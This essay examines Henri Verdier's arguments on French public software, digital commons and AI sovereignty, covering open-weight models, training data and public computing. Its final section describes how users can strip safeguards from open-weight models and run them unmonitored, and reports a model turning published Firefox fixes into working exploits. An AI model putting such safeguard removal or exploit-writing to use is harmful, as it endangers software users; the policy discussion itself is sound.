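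He puts the loss at more than €1 billion over five years, which looks too high as a measure of the damage so far. By his own estimates, French companies earn about €200 million a year in this market, even on a broad definition, so a loss that size would equal all their revenue for five years. The figure seems to include sales these companies hoped to win from Microsoft, which has about 80 per cent of the market. LaSuite's code is also open, and Schaer points out that private companies can build their own products on it.

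Verdier agrees that the state should support French business, but he wants it to help companies compete abroad, not shelter them by paying far above market price. A company that depends on such prices may never find another customer.

Verdier's main reply is that an organisation loses the ability to buy well once it can no longer build for itself. He recalled bills that were twenty times too high because officials had no idea what the work should cost. One ministry's computing department had nearly a thousand people but only two developers. In some projects the state bought the specifications, the tender documents, help in choosing a supplier, the work itself and the tests to check it.

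This is a good argument for employing more developers, but it does not show what they should build. A ministry could instead use their knowledge to negotiate the purchase of a product from Jamespot or Wimi. Tchap illustrates Verdier's reasoning better than LaSuite as a whole, because he could compare its cost with a commercial offer.

Procurement rules can also push officials towards the largest suppliers. The people who set up France's health data platform chose Microsoft because Ugap, the state's general purchasing body, offered no other option, and they wanted to avoid a tender that could take three years. Verdier had suggested a separate purchasing body for computing, since Ugap buys everything from software to wallpaper. The platform has since held a tender and chosen Scaleway, a French cloud company.

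The French government tried to settle the dispute with the software companies in a circular of 5 February 2026. Administrations must now look first at existing digital commons and commercial products, and develop their own software only as a last resort. The directorate keeps three tools for use across the state: Tchap, the video-conferencing service Visio and a service for sending large files. Ministries can choose other suppliers for the rest. Numeum, the industry's trade body, welcomed the circular but said several points still needed clarifying.

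The parliamentary committee that heard Verdier largely agreed with him. The Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026) links the state's loss of technical skills to its dependence on non-European suppliers. It estimates that public bodies spend €1.5 billion a year on their software and could already replace €1 billion of it. It also finds that the state had barely begun to bring technical skills back in-house when it suspended the effort.

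## Artificial intelligence as a shared resource

Verdier's ideas about artificial intelligence are less developed than his ideas about software. He can name free software that the state should help maintain, and he has run projects that did so. When he spoke and wrote about AI in 2026, he mostly asked who should decide how it develops and offered few proposals about open models or datasets.

In January 2026 Verdier spoke at the tenth anniversary of Software Heritage, an archive of 28 billion source code files hosted by the Inria Foundation, which he runs. Software Heritage (2026) reports that he described a "common winter", in which a race for power, enclosure and predation has displaced cooperation. He compared it with the "AI winters" of past decades, when interest in AI collapsed but researchers in France and Canada kept working. He believes the commons will recover too, because society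 will have "no choice" but to cooperate again. The comparison is less encouraging than he intended, because when the last AI winter ended, companies with large stores of data and computing power turned much of that research into private products.

Verdier was more specific about data in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a conversation with the philosopher Anne Alombert and the entrepreneur Philippe Lemoine. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, had accused China's AI industry of stealing American property. Verdier called this a thief robbing a thief, arguing that companies had built AI models mainly by copying the whole web without respecting any licence. He wondered whether the law needs a "right of humanity" to deal with firms that master, and perhaps capture, all the world's knowledge.

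His enclosure argument takes a different form here, because Wikipedia remains available after a company copies it, but the company keeps the model it trained on the copy to itself. Alombert suggested that AI companies should pay into a democratically managed common fund to finance good content and collaborative platforms. This would be simpler than paying every author separately and would give something back to the volunteers whose work the companies used.

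### Who should decide

Verdier's 2026 essay for the Open Government Partnership, *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI*, is about democratic control of AI. Despite the title, he does not propose that the public should own models, data or computers.

He writes that a handful of companies, investors and researchers drive AI development, and that governments have agreed on broad principles without changing Silicon Valley's direction. Meanwhile, public bodies are signing contracts and writing procurement rules. Once they depend on a supplier, changing course becomes much harder, as he thinks social media has shown. He therefore considers the next two years decisive and wants the people affected by AI to take part in the decisions now, through continuous public deliberation.

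In March 2026 he had been more hopeful, telling the Assemblée nationale that dominant positions in digital technology are rarely permanent and that today's giants may fall within five years. The two views are compatible if he means different kinds of dominance. A company can lose its lead in the market while a ministry remains stuck with its software, which is why he wanted the exit test in the 2015 cloud contract.

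Verdier's examples of deliberation about AI are modest. The Dominican Republic is writing an ethics code with civil society, Nigeria has promised an inclusive framework, and academics and campaigners in Colombia are drafting a bill. These examples show that governments can consult people about AI, but Verdier does not report that any of these efforts has changed what a company builds.

Verdier's examples of harm raise another difficulty, because breaking up Silicon Valley's oligopoly would not have helped the victims. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income to claim welfare debts they often did not owe. In Britain, an algorithm lowered many of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed in 2020. Dutch fraud-detection software helped officials accuse innocent families. Governments ran all three systems, and none needed a large AI model. The victims lacked independent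 oversight and an effective appeal, which Verdier rightly demands.

In the conversation with Alombert, he also misdescribed Anthropic's "constitutional AI" as an effort to align its models with the US Constitution. The constitution is a document of principles that the company writes itself. This correction strengthens his case for public deliberation, since a private firm is choosing the values.

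Verdier complains that global discussions of "AI safety" have often focused on unknown existential risks while today's harms go unaddressed. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who chairs the International AI Safety Report, answered this kind of objection in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He argued that a democracy can discuss several problems at once, and that nobody would ask people to stop talking about the long-term effects of climate change because they also need to adapt to it now.

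Bengio's reply is persuasive unless the two concerns compete for the same money or political attention, and Verdier gives no evidence that they do. The European laws he mentions alongside his complaint deal mostly with present harms. Independent testing and a duty to report incidents would also help with both concerns.

### The Paris summit

Verdier had worked on these questions as a diplomat before he wrote the essay. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he was the French envoy for global AI governance. Anne Bouverot was the president's special envoy for the summit, and Martin Tisné was responsible for public-interest AI, which is AI developed and governed to serve public goals, often with open data, open models and public funding.

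More than 60 countries, including India, Brazil and China, signed a declaration in favour of inclusive, sustainable and open AI, according to Software Heritage's *Beyond Stargate* (2026). The United Kingdom and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, did not sign.

Ten countries, including France, Germany and India, endorsed the Paris Charter on public-interest AI, which sets out non-binding principles.

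Current AI, a partnership founded by Tisné, launched with $400 million in commitments from governments, foundations and companies, more than sixty times the initial budget of the European consortium for digital commons. This money had been pledged but not yet paid to projects. Google is one of the backers and also funds Mozilla, but Current AI has several other funders and could survive the loss of one more easily than Mozilla could.

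The charter and Current AI belong to the part of the summit that Tisné led, so they should not count as Verdier's achievements, even though they come closer to his ideas about commons than his own essay does.

### What people can share in an AI system

To train a language model, developers collect a large body of text and run it through a program on thousands of chips. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the program adjusts the model's numerical settings, called weights, to reduce its errors. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Developers can share the data, the code or the weights, and what other people are free to do depends on which of these they share.

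An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer publishes the training data and code. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patient records to a supplier. It can also train the model further on its own documents, and nobody else can switch off its copy. But the hospital cannot tell from the weights alone what data the model was trained on, and it could not rebuild the model from scratch.

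The licence may also restrict these freedoms. At the Software Heritage symposium, Anuchika Stanislaus of the France 2030 investment programme accused companies such as Meta of free-riding because they enjoy the reputation of open source while limiting the use of their models by firms above a certain size. Some supporters of the commons want "reciprocal" licences, which would require large users to contribute. Meta's terms protect it from rivals without requiring any such contribution.

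Publishing the training code lets others check and improve the method, but they also need data to repeat the work. Common Corpus can supply it. The French start-up Pleias led the creation of this dataset, with support from the culture ministry. It contains about two trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, taken from out-of-copyright books and newspapers, government documents, open scientific papers, freely licensed code and similar sources.

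A developer can train a model on Common Corpus instead of taking text from the web regardless of its licence, a practice Verdier condemned. A researcher who suspects the model has memorised a passage can search the data for it. A team working on a smaller European language can extract the texts in that language, correct them and add more. If Pleias closed, others could carry on with their copies, as they could with OpenStreetMap.

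Common Corpus is small compared with the datasets used to train the largest models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, over seven times as many as Common Corpus contains. Its out-of-copyright books also contain dated language and few facts about the present. Pleias has trained models of up to three billion parameters on the dataset, which shows that openly licensed data can support small models, but not that it could support a leading one.

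The French state is funding a similar effort for software. Inria Chile's *Software preservation, open science, responsible AI* describes CodeCommons, a two-year project led by Inria that adds developers' discussions and error reports to the Software Heritage archive. The project also builds tools for selecting training data and using it on national supercomputers. The organisers hope smaller, better datasets will reduce the computing power needed for training.

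Unlike data, code and weights, computing power is a rival resource, because a chip that is training one model cannot train another at the same time. People can share a supercomputer only by dividing up its hours, so somebody has to pay for it and decide who goes first.

### The race for giant models

In March 2026 Verdier told the deputies that Europe was trapped in a race to build bigger models. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he blamed the belief that one or two AIs with trillions of parameters would inevitably dominate. He called this ideological domination and said that China, India and many European researchers did not think giant models were the future.

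China's best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, is hard to reconcile with that statement. Its page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the scale Verdier was describing. Chinese companies may also be working on smaller models, but they are still competing at that scale.

Open-weight models are close behind the leading closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common index of test results and measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

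The figure changes daily. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap will keep growing until a better open model appears. By December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

Three months is an optimistic estimate, since other measurements give a wider gap. Epoch AI's capabilities index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

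Even with a lag of ten months, Europe would have much more choice than if every capable model were closed. If the US government ordered American companies to stop serving a European ministry, the ministry could run Kimi on European machines. Moonshot could not withdraw the weights, but it could stop releasing new ones, and the ministry's copy would then fall behind. The ministry would also depend on a Chinese company's choices about what the model learned and how it answers. In Verdier's terms, Europe would gain a degree of freedom but not the ability to produce the next model itself.

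Raschka names only the leading Chinese and American models, so his comparison does not show how far behind European companies are. Isabelle Rauch, vice-chair of the committee of inquiry, called the French developer Mistral AI an exception while presiding over the company's hearing in May 2026. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), she notes that Mistral's model is open source and that all its main competitors come from outside Europe. One company is a weak basis for the competitive market that Verdier regards as a form of autonomy.

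### Verdier's industrial alternative

Verdier wants Europe to compete in industrial AI. He borrowed the former European commissioner Thierry Breton's image of an open "boulevard" to describe the opportunity for systems that would transform production. These systems would use non-public data and would need a source of income other than advertising. He suggested aiming to cut European factories' use of energy and raw materials by 30 per cent.

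In June he argued that large American companies were badly placed to do this because their core business is behavioural advertising, and he put advertising at only 1 per cent of world output. He said factories, farmers, lawyers and teachers don't need a model containing everything about everyone, and Silicon Valley doesn't hold the data they do need. He expects small models that are useful locally and consume far less energy. Lemoine, who shares this hope, noted that a model with three to seven billion parameters can run on a personal computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has at least 400 times as many parameters.

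Verdier is probably right about many narrow tasks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models to automate repetitive work, and that this will attract investment in efficient, specialised models. But he underestimates large models when he calls them products for the market and for marketing. Developers now compete to build ones that can write and run software, which every industry uses.

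Europe's own industrial plans also include language models. Fraunhofer, Inria and Institut Mines-Télécom (2026) led a Franco-German dialogue that began in Berlin in January 2025 with more than 40 participants and drew up plans for different industries. They submitted their report to both governments on 17 April 2026. According to Fraunhofer, the proposals for energy include language models built for that sector. In agriculture and food, the partners want AI to improve performance and make products easier to trace.

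A specialised model is often built from a general one, which someone still has to supply. Ifri (2025), the French institute of international relations, also sees Europe's main opportunity in adapting models to industry, but it advises using the resources of the large technology companies and calls total independence illusory. Under Verdier's industrial strategy, a manufacturer that adapts a closed American model would still depend on its American supplier. An open-weight model would let the manufacturer adapt the model on its own machines and keep its production data private.

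The privacy of factory data limits how much of industrial AI can be a commons. Verdier thinks Europe has an advantage because its factories hold data that others lack, but a company has little reason to share the data that improve its model with competitors. The general model, the tools and the standards for describing machines can be open while the most valuable data stay private. This arrangement could give Europe more control without creating a commons like Wikipedia.

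### Why open weights need public computers

Running a giant model is expensive even when the download is free. Kimi's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes when stored at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, which is still far too much for an ordinary computer, so a town hall cannot install Kimi on an old laptop as it can LibreOffice.

In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model, unlike most software, needs substantial resources before people can use it: computing power, further training, a service to deliver it and someone to oversee it. Only a few organisations can currently provide these. They therefore want governments to complement open models with public infrastructure and institutions that keep the models accessible, maintained and under public control. Their argument resembles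 Robin Berjon's point that publishing a search engine's code does not create a competitor to Google.

The Indian payment system that Verdier admires is a limited guide to sharing artificial intelligence. It consists mainly of rules and API designs, whereas a language model needs a powerful computer each time someone asks it a question.

Hakim Hacid of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, which publishes the open-weight Falcon models, told the Software Heritage symposium that sovereign AI is "just a dream" without control of infrastructure and energy. Journal du Net's *Souveraineté de l'IA* (2026) reports that two researchers from the AI Now Institute similarly criticize the European Union for treating cloud computing and AI as separate markets. They say a country cannot have sovereignty in AI without sovereignty in the cloud.

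A public data centre would remove only some of this dependence. The think tank Digital New Deal studied 25 national strategies and found that most countries remain structurally dependent on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models despite massive investment, according to Szczepanski (2026) in *AI*.

Verdier faced the same problem when a deputy asked him about Campus IA, a giant site planned at Fouju, south-east of Paris. The Emirati fund MGX is investing $35 billion, and the American chipmaker Nvidia and Mistral are also involved. Verdier replied that France needs foreign investment and that heavy physical infrastructure is unlikely to leave overnight. His answer addresses the risk of losing access because the investors leave, but it does not settle who will decide which users get the computing power, or what happens if the supply of new chips stops.

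DeepSeek is the best evidence that openness can reduce the cost of developing AI. Bouverot told the symposium that the Chinese company's success proved AI was not reserved for very rich, closed American firms. The reported $6 million cost of its model is not comparable with the $500 billion announced for the American Stargate project, because the first figure covers a single training run and leaves out earlier research, while the second is for infrastructure that many models will use. A European public programme would cost far less than Stargate, but it could not expect to keep up with the leading companies on $6 million.

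### Copies that nobody can recall

The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts under Bengio's direction, warns that developers cannot recall open weights once released. Users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily than a closed model's, and can run the model where nobody monitors them. A company that sells access to a closed model can block a criminal's account or correct a dangerous fault for everyone at once. These controls are imperfect, but the publisher of an open model has neither over copies already downloaded.

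Open weights are attractive for sovereignty because no government can take a model away from a French ministry, but this also means that no government can take it away from a criminal group.

The danger is already real in cybersecurity. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The developers had published the fixes in the code but had not yet delivered them to users. An attacker could use the model to identify a weakness from its fix and exploit it before users received the update.

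Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to reduce this risk by measuring the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately lowering it (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). This is better than releasing the model unchanged, but users with the weights can train it further and may restore some of that ability.

The objection applies most strongly to the most capable general models and only weakly to a small model that adjusts a factory's ovens. It hardly applies to Common Corpus, which contains material people could already read. Verdier's preference for small, specialised systems therefore avoids much of the risk, though he does not make this argument himself. In his essay, he lists the spread of cyber intrusion tools among the threats he fears but does not connect it to open models.

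The delay between closed and open models, which Europeans measure as a disadvantage, can also help defenders. If a closed model develops a dangerous skill first, they may have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same skill. They can use that time only if maintainers are available to write the repairs and get them to users quickly, and the Log4j project had only a handful of maintainers.
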